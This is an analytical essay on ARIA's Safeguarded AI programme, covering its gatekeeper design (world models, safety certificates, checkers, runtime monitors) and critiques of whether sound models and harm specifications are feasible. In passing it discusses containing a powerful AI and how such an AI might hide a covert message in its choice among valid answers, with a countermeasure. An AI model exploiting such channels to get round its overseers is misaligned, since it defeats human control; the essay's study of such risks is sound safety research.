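# Outside Judgments of ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme

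## What the programme proposed and who has judged it

Safeguarded AI is a research programme that set out to put powerful artificial intelligence to work under mathematical guarantees of safety. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research, is funding it with £59 million over four years, according to the launch statement, ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024). ARIA reserves its programmes for capabilities that could bring very large social and economic returns and that others would be unlikely to achieve without its help. Work on this one began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", wrote the founding thesis and was the first director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, he has since become technical advisor,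 and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, has replaced him as director.

In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) aimed to use ARIA's funding to demonstrate, in at least one narrow field, an AI system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. The setting was to be one where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. His candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. He hoped that one such demonstration would persuade scientists that AI with quantitative safety guarantees was a practical line of research, which few of them then believed.

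Developers mostly judge an AI model's safety by testing it. They give it a finite list of questions or ask skilled people to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming"), and they release it if the results are good enough. Dalrymple objected that a clean result is weak evidence about inputs that nobody tried, and that users build models into larger programs in more ways than any test can cover. He wanted a guarantee that holds for an infinite family of starting conditions, which no finite list of tests can provide. The mathematician John Baez (2025), in *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, quotes him on a "critical period in the middle", when AI systems are too powerful to connect to the internet, or even to talk to, but still weak enough to contain. The programme aimed to find a way to get useful work out of such a system while keeping it contained.

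### The gatekeeper, step by step

The answer was a gatekeeper: a system that lets an AI's output be used only if it comes with a checked safety guarantee. A controller for a power grid shows how it would work. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion in 2022/3, so even a small improvement would be worth a good deal. Suppose the operator wants an AI-built controller to decide which power stations and batteries to turn up or down. (The details of the grid below are only illustrative.)

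People and AI begin by writing a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the setting in which the controller will act. It consists of a state space, which covers every condition the grid can be in (frequency, line flows, battery charge, demand), and dynamics, the rules for which states can follow which. Dalrymple expected specially trained AI models to extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers and to suggest parts of the world model, which engineers would then discuss much as programmers review code. Teams of humans had to audit the result because every later step depends on it.

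The model also has to represent what the engineers don't know. They can give tomorrow's demand a probability distribution because they have years of data, but they may have no defensible distribution for how thousands of new electric-car owners will respond to an untried tariff. For cases like the second, known as Knightian uncertainty, the model includes a set of possibilities, and a proof must hold for every one of them.

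Next, people agree on a specification, a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable. For the grid, it might require that the chance of a regional blackout in the next 24 hours be at most one in 10,000. The specification covers events in the world model as well as the controller's outputs, because an output is harmful only through its effects. Dalrymple gives a subtler example, which limits the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. Mathematics can't determine how high such limits should be, and under the thesis, social scientists would study how the people affected could decide.

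Only now does the powerful AI come in. With no connection to the grid, it trains a controller and searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that shows that the controller meets the specification and that is much easier to check than to find. Dalrymple listed many kinds. One family, the supermartingale certificates, relies on a function V that gives every state of the grid a number, zero or greater. Suppose that V is at least 1 in every blackout state, and that from any other state

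expected value of V after one step ≤ value of V now,

whichever of the Knightian possibilities turns out to be true. Then the probability of ever reaching a blackout is no greater than the value of V at the start. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler in a game that is fair or worse: someone who sits down with a penny has at most one chance in 10,000 of ever holding £100. If V starts at 0.0001, the grid meets its specification. Nobody has had to trace all the possible futures, because a condition on single steps covers them.

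Finding such a function for a real grid would be very hard. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes training a neural network to serve as the certificate where writing one by hand is infeasible. Her examples include a neural controller that must keep a power grid stable.

A small trusted program, the checker, then accepts or rejects the certificate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) says that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do this for a formal proof, so people need to understand the checker but don't have to read the controller or its proof. If the checker rejects the certificate, the AI gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again, and nothing goes to the grid in the meantime. Dalrymple was unsure whether strict proofs would always be feasible, and he widened the plan to admit estimates that only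 approach the right answer as the computation grows. For these estimates, the checker confirms that a randomised calculation ran correctly, which is a weaker assurance than a proof, although the word "guarantee" can hide the difference.

The final step is supervision during use. A monitor checks whether measurements from the live grid stay within the range the world model allows. When the measurements fall outside that range, a simpler backup controller takes over, which gives up some performance for stronger guarantees over a wider range of situations. Switching the controller off without a replacement would not work, because a grid always needs to be controlled. The backup can also make the proof easier. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes an arrangement that requires proof only that the main controller will, over the next few steps, leave the system in a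 condition from which the backup can recover.

### What the guarantee covers

The operator ends up with a statement that, for every possibility in the world model, the probability of harm within the stated period is at most the stated ceiling. This statement applies to the real grid only as far as the model does, as Dalrymple and his co-authors openly acknowledge. They require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much.

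They also give a simple formula for how errors in the model limit the assurance a proof can provide. Suppose a proof shows that the controller meets its specification in the model, and that the model has a probability of at most δ of being wrong at each of n steps. Then one should believe that the controller will meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. For example, if a grid model works in five-minute steps and has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, the assurance over a day's 288 steps is about 97%, even if the proof is flawless. An operator who wanted no more than one blackout in 10,000 days would have to improve the model or rely on the monitor and the backup.

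The plan therefore depends on a sound model, meaning one that leaves out nothing that can happen, and a specification that captures what people want to prevent. The checker cannot detect a mistake in either. If the engineers forgot that a whole class of solar inverters can trip at once, or wrote a specification that counts blackouts but ignores burnt-out transformers, the checker will still accept the certificate.

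Failures in the mathematics are at least easy to notice. The programme needs AI that can find certificates for systems of realistic size. It also needs mathematics that can join the parts of a grid, which mixes continuous physics, on-off switches, random weather and neural networks, each with its own modelling tradition. For this the programme chose category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures by how they relate and combine. If either the AI or the mathematics falls short, the operator gets no certificate. ARIA will have wasted money, but nobody will have trusted a false assurance.

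The remaining premises are economic. A certified controller has to run the grid at least roughly as well as an uncertified one could, and someone has to choose to install it.

### The three areas and the redirection

Dalrymple divided the programme into areas, each intended to refute a common belief. For the tooling area, which he called "scaffolding", the belief was that nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. This area was to build the modelling language, the checker and the software through which people would use them. For the machine-learning area, the belief was that training AI to satisfy such a specification would never be worthwhile. For the applications area, it was that even if all of this worked, ordinary AI would spread through the economy instead.

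Between November 2025 and May 2026 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area, widened the tooling area and shifted applications towards cybersecurity. The programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified software, hardware and, eventually, control systems. It no longer relies on an international consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

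ARIA originally labelled the technical areas TA1, TA2 and TA3, but after the cancellation it changed the label for applications from TA3 to TA2. "TA2" therefore means machine learning in papers from before the redirection and applications in the 2026 thesis, so it is safer to refer to the areas by name.

### Who has judged it

Independent critics are the furthest from the programme. Ammann's reply names two whose objections she found the most substantive: Andrew Dickson, who wrote the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop that drafted *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and was offered co-authorship. In the comments under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, he says that he admires the people involved but does not believe their core claims, and that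 he regards the agenda as "vaporware" until someone shows him a working project. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old and ARIA-funded projects that would serve as tests were under way.

Some mathematicians had the chance to take part and chose not to. Baez is the clearest case, even though the programme uses some of his mathematics and his former student Brendan Fong runs the Topos Institute, whose UK branch ARIA largely funds. Baez wrote that he had "no idea how successful it will be". He is uneasy about what people might do with the tools if they work, rather than convinced that they won't.

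Funded researchers know the work from the inside but also have a stake in it. Matteo Capucci, a category theorist on the programme, replied to Baez that he and his colleagues were doing "next-gen control theory" for processes such as grid balancing, which is a much more modest aim than containing superhuman AI. His reply helps show how participants understood their job, but it is poor evidence that the job can be done.

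ARIA's own staff are the best source on what the programme intended and why it changed. They are advocates for its premises, so what they say about whether those premises are true deserves more weight when it goes against their interest. Dalrymple has now given some evidence of this kind. *Alignment with Awakening*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a 2026 podcast interview, introduces him as someone who has changed his mind in public.

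*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is harder to classify as an outside judgment, because two of its 17 authors, Dalrymple (joint lead) and Ammann, are from the programme itself. The others, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, put their names to a family of proposals that the paper calls guaranteed safe AI, and Safeguarded AI is one of these. Every proposal in the family combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, which produces the guarantee. Other proposals in the family would learn a distribution of models from data, or build upwards from the laws of physics and tamper-proof hardware.

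Most of the published criticism is also aimed at the family, and how far it applies to this programme depends on the claim being criticised. Dickson's point that proofs concern only simplified representations of the world applies in full, because the gatekeeper needs a world model. His charge that advocates expect to "guarantee failure rates of 0%" for complex AI in the physical world mostly does not apply, since Dalrymple asked for an upper limit on the probability of harm and was willing to accept less than a strict proof.

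One commenter asked Ammann how anybody could write a sound model of human psychology. That is a serious problem for an AI that talks to the public but a much smaller one for a grid controller. Dalrymple had restricted early applications to matters that scientists already understand and can measure.

Objections about the messiness of physical systems are weaker against the present cybersecurity work than against the 2024 plan, because a proof about software can take much of its world model from the definition of the programming language. They still matter, though, because Ammann's thesis still lists energy, transport and medical devices as next areas for the work.

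## Whether a trustworthy model of the world can be built

A proof that a grid controller is safe applies only to the model of the grid. Critics consider this the plan's most serious weakness. Its defenders agree that the proof has this limit, but the two sides disagree about how much assurance it provides about the real grid.

### How errors in the model weaken the guarantee

A trajectory is a complete history of the grid over some period, including every frequency, line flow and switch position. The model assigns a probability to any set of trajectories, which may differ from that set's probability on the real grid. Let H be the set of trajectories that include a regional blackout. A certificate shows that the model assigns H a probability of at most ε.

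Now suppose that the model's probability and the real one never differ by more than δ, whichever set of trajectories one picks. (Mathematicians call the largest such difference the total variation distance.) Since H is one of these sets,

real probability of H ≤ probability of H in the model + δ ≤ ε + δ.

A better proof lowers ε but leaves δ unchanged. Without more information, nobody can improve on this bound, because the whole difference might fall on H.

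Errors also build up over time. Suppose that, from any state, the model's probabilities for the next step are within η of the true ones. If the model and the real grid start in the same state, one can pair their random outcomes so that they diverge at each step with probability at most η. The probability that they diverge within n steps, and therefore δ, is then at most 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ, which is never more than nη. If ε is zero, the result is Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for a flawless proof in a model that may be wrong at each step.

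Suppose ε and the error per step are both one in a million, and there are 100,000 steps, or nearly a year at five minutes a step. Then nη is 0.1. The operator has a proof that a blackout has a one-in-a-million chance in the model, but can conclude only that the real chance is below about one in ten. To make δ as small as ε, the error per step would have to be at most one in 100 billion. Records can't establish a rate that small. To be 95% confident that one particular kind of surprise happens less than once in a million steps, the operator would need about three million steps without it, or 28 years of five-minute readings. For one in 100 billion, it would take nearly three million years.

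The bound is an upper limit, and the real risk may be far lower because most modelling errors have nothing to do with blackouts. Total variation can also treat a tiny error as the largest possible one. If a model predicts exactly 50.00 hertz at noon and the truth is exactly 50.01, the distance is 1, the maximum, even though the difference wouldn't matter to an operator.

Errors in the model may also matter more than they did in the past, because an AI that searches for the controller with the best results in the model will tend to pick one that benefits from the model's errors. If the model understates how quickly a power line overheats, the best-scoring controllers may be the ones that overload lines. A model that predicted the grid well under its old controller can therefore predict it less accurately under a new one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, likewise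 concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety, because errors can spread into decisions and persist when the system updates itself.

### What a set of models repairs, and what it costs

To handle Knightian uncertainty, the programme requires the certificate to hold for every model in a set, which removes part of the difficulty. If the true behaviour of the grid is in the set, the real probability of a blackout is at most ε, with no δ in the bound however many steps there are. It is then enough to show that the set contains the true behaviour, rather than that one model is extremely close to it.

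Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes accuracy from exactness. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without predicting the exact temperature. She uses the term "sound overapproximation" for a set of possible behaviours that is certain to include the real one.

Simple interval arithmetic can give bounds that are wider than necessary. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives an example in which x is any number from 0 to 1. The value of x − x is always 0, but the method gives a range from −1 to 1 because it treats the two x's as if they could differ. Cutting the original interval into ten pieces and treating each separately narrows the range to between −0.1 and 0.1. But with 20 uncertain quantities, cutting each into ten pieces produces 10²⁰ combinations. Other methods keep track of which quantities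 vary together, and Omohundro expects AI theorem provers to find tight bounds where simple methods fail.

On a grid, a model this loose might allow demand in every town to reach its record at the same moment. The operator would have to pay for reserves to cover a peak that can't happen, or the AI would find no controller that passes. Hatfield-Dodds has called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations tight enough to be useful are feasible. That is too sweeping for simple machinery, though it is a fair warning about anything much larger. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers already write adequate models by hand for aeroplane controllers, where they know or can control the surroundings.

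A checker also cannot confirm that a set of models contains the truth. Ammann's example of a successful abstraction shows how easily this claim can go unsupported. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. Ammann acknowledges that the springs had no certified limit on their error. The result is evidence that a crude model can be good enough to beat beginners, but a sound model has to achieve much more than that.

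She would rely on the monitor to catch such errors during use. Hatfield-Dodds replied that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", but the monitor is still useful because it checks the assumption on which the proof depends. It helps only if a departure from the model can be detected before the harm occurs.

### Dickson's five limitations

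Dickson (2024) makes the fullest case against such models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He started by noting that nobody has proofs of this kind today. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money with or without advanced AI, so he argued that examples would already exist if such proofs were close to practical. He mainly criticized a 2023 paper by Tegmark and Omohundro on provably safe systems, but he applied the same five limitations to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

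Proofs work on symbols, and Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He gave the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, as an example of what formal verification can do. Engineers proved that the onboard software would not fail through bugs in its own code, but they proved nothing about the landing. In one analysis he cites, computer and software failures make up about 20% of the risk to a Mars mission, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk. No self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, either. Dickson concluded that, at best, we may get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods.

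Omohundro replied to him in the comments that he agreed with many of the details but thought physicists do have complete rules for everyday life. He relied on the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity account for everything in ordinary experience. These theories have passed every test at energies below 10¹¹ electronvolts and away from extreme gravity, and a chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts. Other commenters doubted that this helps an engineer. One wrote that nobody could work out from particle physics how water freezes under pressure without looking at experiments on water.

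Omohundro's argument from engineering is stronger. Mechanical and electrical engineers already have precise models, derived partly from physics and partly from tests. Many disciplines stack these models. A chip designer's digital circuit, for example, rests on a physical layout, which rests on electrodynamics. Omohundro also supplied the best example of how a stack can fail, an attack known as Rowhammer. The attacker repeatedly accesses certain memory cells until bits flip in adjacent cells, and can use this to extract cryptographic keys. A proof about the digital circuit gives no protection, because the attack happens a layer below. Omohundro wants engineers to model that layer too, and AI to rewrite programs so that they never produce the dangerous patterns. This would deal with a known attack like Rowhammer, but an undiscovered one would still lie outside the model, and attackers, unlike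 natural faults, have a reason to look for what the model leaves out.

**The worst threats are too complex to model.** Dickson thought that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body together over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A chatbot that might spread disinformation is no easier to model, because the modeller can't know whether a user will post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger. He also doubted that anyone could define disinformation precisely, since a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context.

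**Nobody can collect the starting data.** Even the right rules are useless without the starting state they apply to. Dickson gives the example of a project in which Google scientists took years to map about one-millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data.

This is the limitation to which Omohundro has the clearest reply. Simulation from an exact starting point is only one way to prove something about a system. Take a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k. If x is its displacement, v its speed and a its acceleration, then ma = −kx. Its energy is

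E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

and the rate at which E changes is v(ma + kx), which is zero. The energy therefore stays the same, and the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, however long one waits. The proof doesn't need the starting position or speed. A ceiling on the starting energy is enough.

Dickson was therefore wrong to ask for complete data in every case. But the reply works best where a measurable quantity, such as energy, limits what can happen. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which somebody has to infer from observations.

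Dickson doubted that AI would help build the model in time. He granted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but argued that modelling is harder and that experts have already spent millions of hours on it. An AI at the level of a human expert would only add to the number of experts. If finishing the model takes superintelligence, the help will come after the danger. Omohundro replied with a forecast that AI would reach the level of a PhD mathematician at theorem proving by 2026, but Dickson had already conceded that AI would improve at this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* has a more relevant answer. Under the programme's plan, AI would draft parts of the model for experts to audit, and Ammann expects it to find counterexamples as well.

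Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested the first half of that arrangement in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. They asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to turn written descriptions into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. The researchers had written reference models for nine simple games, and each language model tried three times to model each one. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a strict audit of whether they ran and were internally consistent. Only 28 matched the structure of the reference model, even though the comparison covered just the first three moves. GPT-5.6 Sol matched it in 8 of its 27 attempts, and Claude Opus 5 in one of its 27.

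The language models' main error was adding structure. For a gatekeeper, this is less dangerous than omitting it, since a set of models may safely include things that can't happen. On the researchers' measure of how much of the reference a result reproduced, the best language model averaged 56%. The test was severe, because it could penalise a result that merely split one state into two, and the researchers counted only first drafts, written with the language models' reasoning switched off and without expert correction. The test doesn't show what experts and AI could write together, but it gives a good reason not to replace the experts' audit with an automatic consistency check. It also used games with known rules, and a power grid is far harder to model.

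**A proof may describe a different machine.** Even with a sound proof about a DNA synthesiser, a buyer would need to know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wires and transistors. Dickson thought that this would take intensive and continuous physical inspection. Ammann would tie the certificate to the machine with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. This addresses swapped or altered machines, but engineers would still have to look for manufacturing defects, as with any other difference between the model and the world.

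### Dalrymple's defence of explicit models

Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised a more general worry with Dalrymple in 2026. Labenz had never understood how anyone could become confident enough in a world model to let an AI act on it. It felt to him like "passing off my uncertainty from one place to another". Hatfield-Dodds had made the same complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

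Dalrymple and colleagues replied to this in 2024 that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes them explicit. They are right, but the strategies don't all depend on the same beliefs. A proof covers every situation in the model but nothing that the engineers left out. Tests on the real grid complement it because, although they cover few situations, they include everything about those situations that the engineers forgot to model.

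They also argued that any AI able to reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. That argument is weaker because an AI might predict the world well with a neural network that nobody can read. A plan also needs only one route to work, whereas a safety proof has to cover all of them.

Moving the uncertainty is still worthwhile if it becomes easier for people to inspect. Operators can't read a large neural controller, but they may be able to read a description of their own grid, and they can reuse that description for the next controller. In his reply to Labenz, Dalrymple gives three reasons to expect world models to be easier to trust than the systems they constrain.

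The model he has in mind answers bounded questions, such as whether one can prove that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He said people imagine a simulator instead, and so object that nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead. The weight on the spring shows how a question can be answered without a forecast. Energy conservation alone won't give a probability as low as 1% for the hurricanes, though. That would also require well-tested facts about how often storms form.

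His second reason is that the best scientific theories are simple. Engineering designs can have billions of parts, and a superintelligent AI's proof might be too long for anyone to follow, but its assumptions would be short enough for people to check. Scientists have tested those assumptions at energies and lengths far beyond anything that affects infrastructure. The audit he describes would still occupy thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

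A system that follows simple laws can still need a complicated model. The equations for an electrical transformer fit on a page, but a model of Britain's grid also needs a list of its transformers, with their ages, settings and faults. Several centuries of scientific success are good evidence for the equations, but they provide no evidence that the list is accurate.

Dalrymple would allow neural networks inside the proof, provided their errors have proven limits. A network might propose a solution to an equation for fluid flow, and a checker could measure how closely the solution satisfies the equation. That measurement isn't enough to establish safety, because a tiny mismatch can grow exponentially in a turbulent flow, so a solution that nearly satisfies the equation may still end up far from the true flow. The proof must also show that this growth stays within a limit.

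The assumptions would be entirely symbolic and readable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks world models from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (the specification must hold in every possible world). A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model fully audited by human experts is at level 3, and a model proved to follow from physics is at level 4. Dalrymple's description fits level 3, with level 4 as an ambition for the parts where the physics is best established.

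His third reason is a method called assume-guarantee reasoning, which breaks one enormous proof into many smaller ones. Suppose engineers show that if the frequency has stayed between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz so far, a battery will deliver the power requested of it in the next second. Suppose they also show that if the battery has delivered the requested power so far, the frequency will stay in that range for the next second. If the frequency is in range and the battery is delivering the requested power at the start, both will still be true after one second, then after two, and so on.

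When such statements are only probable, their chances of failure add up. If each of 100 parts has at most a one-in-a-million chance of breaking its guarantee over the whole period, the chance that any of them does is at most one in 10,000, even if the failures are related. Nobody has to go through the combined states of all the parts, which would number 10¹⁰⁰ if each had only ten. But every connection has to be in the model. If the battery also depends on a mobile phone network that nobody wrote down, the statement about the battery is simply false. (Joining statements from different kinds of model is the task for which the programme chose category theory.)

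### Power grids and supply chains

All three reasons apply well to a power grid. Its safety depends largely on bounded questions about frequency, voltage and temperature. Engineers know the laws of circuits and generators, and for much of the equipment they can use energy arguments like the one for the spring. Generators, batteries and substations have clear boundaries where engineers can state assumptions and guarantees, and operators can monitor most of them continuously.

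Errors are more likely in the list of equipment than in the physics. Someone may have recorded a relay setting wrongly, or not known that two kinds of inverter share a fault. Engineers can find many such errors through slow, routine inspection. Hostile interference is harder to rule out, because an attacker who falsifies the measurements may cause both the controller and the monitor to err. Dickson's objections therefore cast doubt on very small risk estimates, but they don't show that a useful grid model is impossible. A proof that the controller keeps the grid in states that a trusted backup can handle is easier to believe than a claim that blackouts have a one-in-a-million chance.

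Dalrymple names supply chains alongside grids, but they fit his account less well. One simple law is exact: tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus deliveries minus what people take. We can use it to answer some bounded questions without a forecast. For example, if a hospital has a 30-day supply of a drug and never uses it at more than one and a half times the normal rate, the supply will last at least 20 days without a delivery.

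No scientific law keeps the rate below that limit, however. Strikes, export bans and bankruptcies can stop deliveries, and people may hoard a product because they have heard that it is scarce. Engineers can include these possibilities in the set of models, but then the hospital has to hold more stock for the same guarantee. Assumptions and guarantees seem to suit supply chains, because companies already have contracts with one another. But two suppliers that appear to be each other's backup may both depend on one factory the buyer has never heard of. Many shortages develop over days or weeks, so a monitor can give people time to step in. A supply-chain proof can be a good guide to how much stock to hold under stated conditions, but it deserves much less trust as an upper limit on the real chance of a shortage.

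### Pathogens

The critics' case is strongest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that what they make is safe for humans. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who has spent years building software-testing tools and says he likes formal verification, called this a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists don't know what all the DNA in a human does. By his account, about 40% of the RNA is unknown, and researchers recently found that some of it assembles itself into rectangles in the gut, though no one knows why. The proof would also need far more advanced quantum chemistry than exists today.

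Ammann tries to pose a more limited question in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Predicting how often a patient will cough would require simulating a whole body. But to show that a virus can't infect a human, she argues, it is enough to model every pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, and find that none would let the virus in. Each calculation covers a patch of cell membrane with a radius of 100 nanometres. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, because a cautious test usually rejects some safe cases.

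This clever reduction answers Dickson's demand for a simulated body, but it is sound only if viruses get in through one pair of proteins at a time. A virus that needed two of its proteins to act together could escape it. The reduction also doesn't cover a sequence that codes for a poison, or what a harmless virus might become after mutating. Dalrymple's appeal to simple laws doesn't help much, since the relevant facts concern thousands of particular proteins that differ between people. Assume-guarantee reasoning needs parts whose connections are known, and Hatfield-Dodds's examples are about unknown connections. Ammann says that the wider defence she builds on this idea, with stored antibodies and constant monitoring, is too hard for current capabilities.

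Some related claims are easier to verify. One of Dickson's critics pointed out that some of the proposals he attacked were narrower than he implied, such as a synthesiser that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Proving this requires a model of the machine and a good list, but no model of the body. By 2026 Dalrymple had also turned to an easier claim. He told The Cognitive Revolution that one would verify that a highly automated factory makes only protective equipment, such as masks, instead of trying to verify that a genetic code isn't a virus. Physical barriers would then keep people from breathing in the pathogen. This plan is sensible, but it doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the original one.

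### Human behaviour

People are part of most systems worth controlling, including power grids. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and say such a model would amount to an artificial general intelligence. They propose instead to model each person as having a set of possible behaviours and to require the proof to hold for all of them.

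This works where something physical limits what people can do. Suppose that 10,000 drivers each have a 7-kilowatt car charger. Together they can't draw more than 70 megawatts, whatever they decide. If each driver had a 30% chance of charging at a given moment, independently of the others, the total would nearly always be between 20 and 22 megawatts, and the operator could hold far less in reserve. Ammann relies on averages of this kind when she says that the approach suits problems in which individual choices cancel out. But a cheap tariff that starts at midnight can make everyone charge at once. The drivers' choices are then no longer independent, and the operator can rely only on the 70-megawatt limit.

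No known laws describe people's choices the way the laws of circuits describe circuits. A system can also undermine the assumptions about people that it relies on. For example, a proof might assume that an operator answers every alarm within five minutes, but operators might stop paying attention after the controller has worked well for a year.

When an AI talks to the public, a world model can't rely on physical limits to rule out reactions. If the model allows every possible reaction to a sentence, only silence would pass the check, because somebody might do something terrible after reading almost anything. Someone has to justify any reaction the model excludes, and language models are unlikely to settle reliably at present which exclusions are justified. When Djaffal and colleagues gave language models 14 scenarios that depended on local customs, naming the country changed the structure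 of the world model that most of them wrote.

Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots. The commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* who asked for a sound model of human psychology had pointed out that defenders say the approach is meant for AI that may be able to exploit human psychology, which is one of the things they can't model. The programme's workaround was to keep such an AI from talking to people and to accept only work that a checker can assess. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, could together remove much of the danger. That is a reasonable hope for power grids and much of the software that runs them,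 but the guarantee wouldn't cover the chatbots that people already use.

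## Whether harm can be specified and safety proved

Even if the world model were perfect and included every relay and inverter on the grid, someone would still have to write down what the controller must never do, and a person or an AI would then have to prove that it never does those things.

Frequency is an easy place to start. If f(t) is the frequency at time t, the operator can require

49.5 ≤ f(t) ≤ 50.5 for every t in the next 24 hours.

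Meters already measure this quantity, and anyone with a record of the day can see whether the controller complied. A requirement that a DNA sequence be harmless cannot be checked this way, because no instrument measures harmlessness. The sequence might do nothing until it combines with something already in the body.

One commenter under Dickson's essay, who is keen on programs that come with proofs, described the same difficulty in software. The commenter thinks engineers can prove that a program has no buffer overflows (a common security hole) or never runs two motors in opposite directions. But a program can also set off an undiscovered bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. To rule that out, engineers would have to account for every effect, however indirect, that the program might have on other systems. The commenter knew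 of no technique that comes close, and expected biology to be much harder.

A perfect world model would solve part of the problem of specifying harm. If it included every database server, engineers could require that no server crash and leave the prover to trace the chains of events. They could also require that nobody fall ill, without listing the ways DNA can make people ill. But people would still have to decide which outcomes are acceptable. Vaccines give some people a fever, and a new crop can feed one region and bankrupt farmers in the next. Someone has to decide how many fevers to accept to save one life, and whether an illness in the grandchildren counts.

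The frequency band is only a stand-in for what people want from a grid. When demand exceeds supply, a controller can keep the frequency at 50 hertz by cutting off power to a city such as Leeds. An operator would therefore add other limits, such as on disconnections and overheated lines. Grid engineers can draw on decades of faults to decide which limits they need. Biologists have lists of known pathogens, but no comparable record for the effects of a new sequence.

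### How the programme narrows the question

Dalrymple's main answer is to avoid the hard cases. He told The Cognitive Revolution that safety cases are possible for narrow uses, meaning those where people can reliably audit the specification of what counts as a hazard. He would therefore rather verify a mask factory than a genome. This restriction leaves out the harder dangers. It also assumes that people know when their audit is reliable, but experts can miss a serious gap even in a short formula.

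Another answer is to limit harm relative to doing nothing. Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this limit from Dalrymple's original. It requires people to describe only a world that the AI has not made worse, rather than a good world.

Trial results alone may not show how likely a drug is to kill someone who would otherwise have lived. Suppose one patient in ten dies without the drug and one in ten dies with it. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may kill a tenth of the patients, all of whom would have lived, and save the tenth who would have died. A trial gives the same figures in both cases because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. The probability that the drug kills someone who would have lived could be anything from 0 to 10%, and only a model of the causes can narrow that range.

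"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. If it meant freezing every control on the grid, a blackout might soon follow, and hardly any harm from the new controller would count, because people would have lost power anyway. A fairer baseline is whatever the present operators would have done. Even then, the ceiling leaves out harm that the AI could have prevented and didn't. It also counts cutting off one street to save a city as harm to the street, without counting the benefit to the city. Ammann leaves such trade-offs to the people affected, and wants research on bargaining formulas that could combine their preferences even when researchers know them only in part.

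Dalrymple's strictest proposal addresses a different danger, that a superintelligent AI might hide something in an answer that meets the specification. If a million mask designs meet the limits on cost, weight and filtering, the AI can send a message of about 20 bits by choosing one of them, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Dalrymple would therefore rank the designs by perhaps 50 further criteria that nobody much cares about, such as smoothness or uniform curvature. The list must be long enough for the AI to prove that there is only one best answer. The AI can then only hand over that answer or withhold it.

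If the designs are computer files, choosing the first in alphabetical order will break any remaining ties. Proving that an answer is the best is much harder. Adding up the length of a delivery route is enough to show that it is under 1,000 miles, but showing that no route is shorter requires an argument that covers every route, and a van can visit 20 stops in more than two quintillion orders. A safety certificate doesn't require such an argument, because it concerns one controller and one ceiling.

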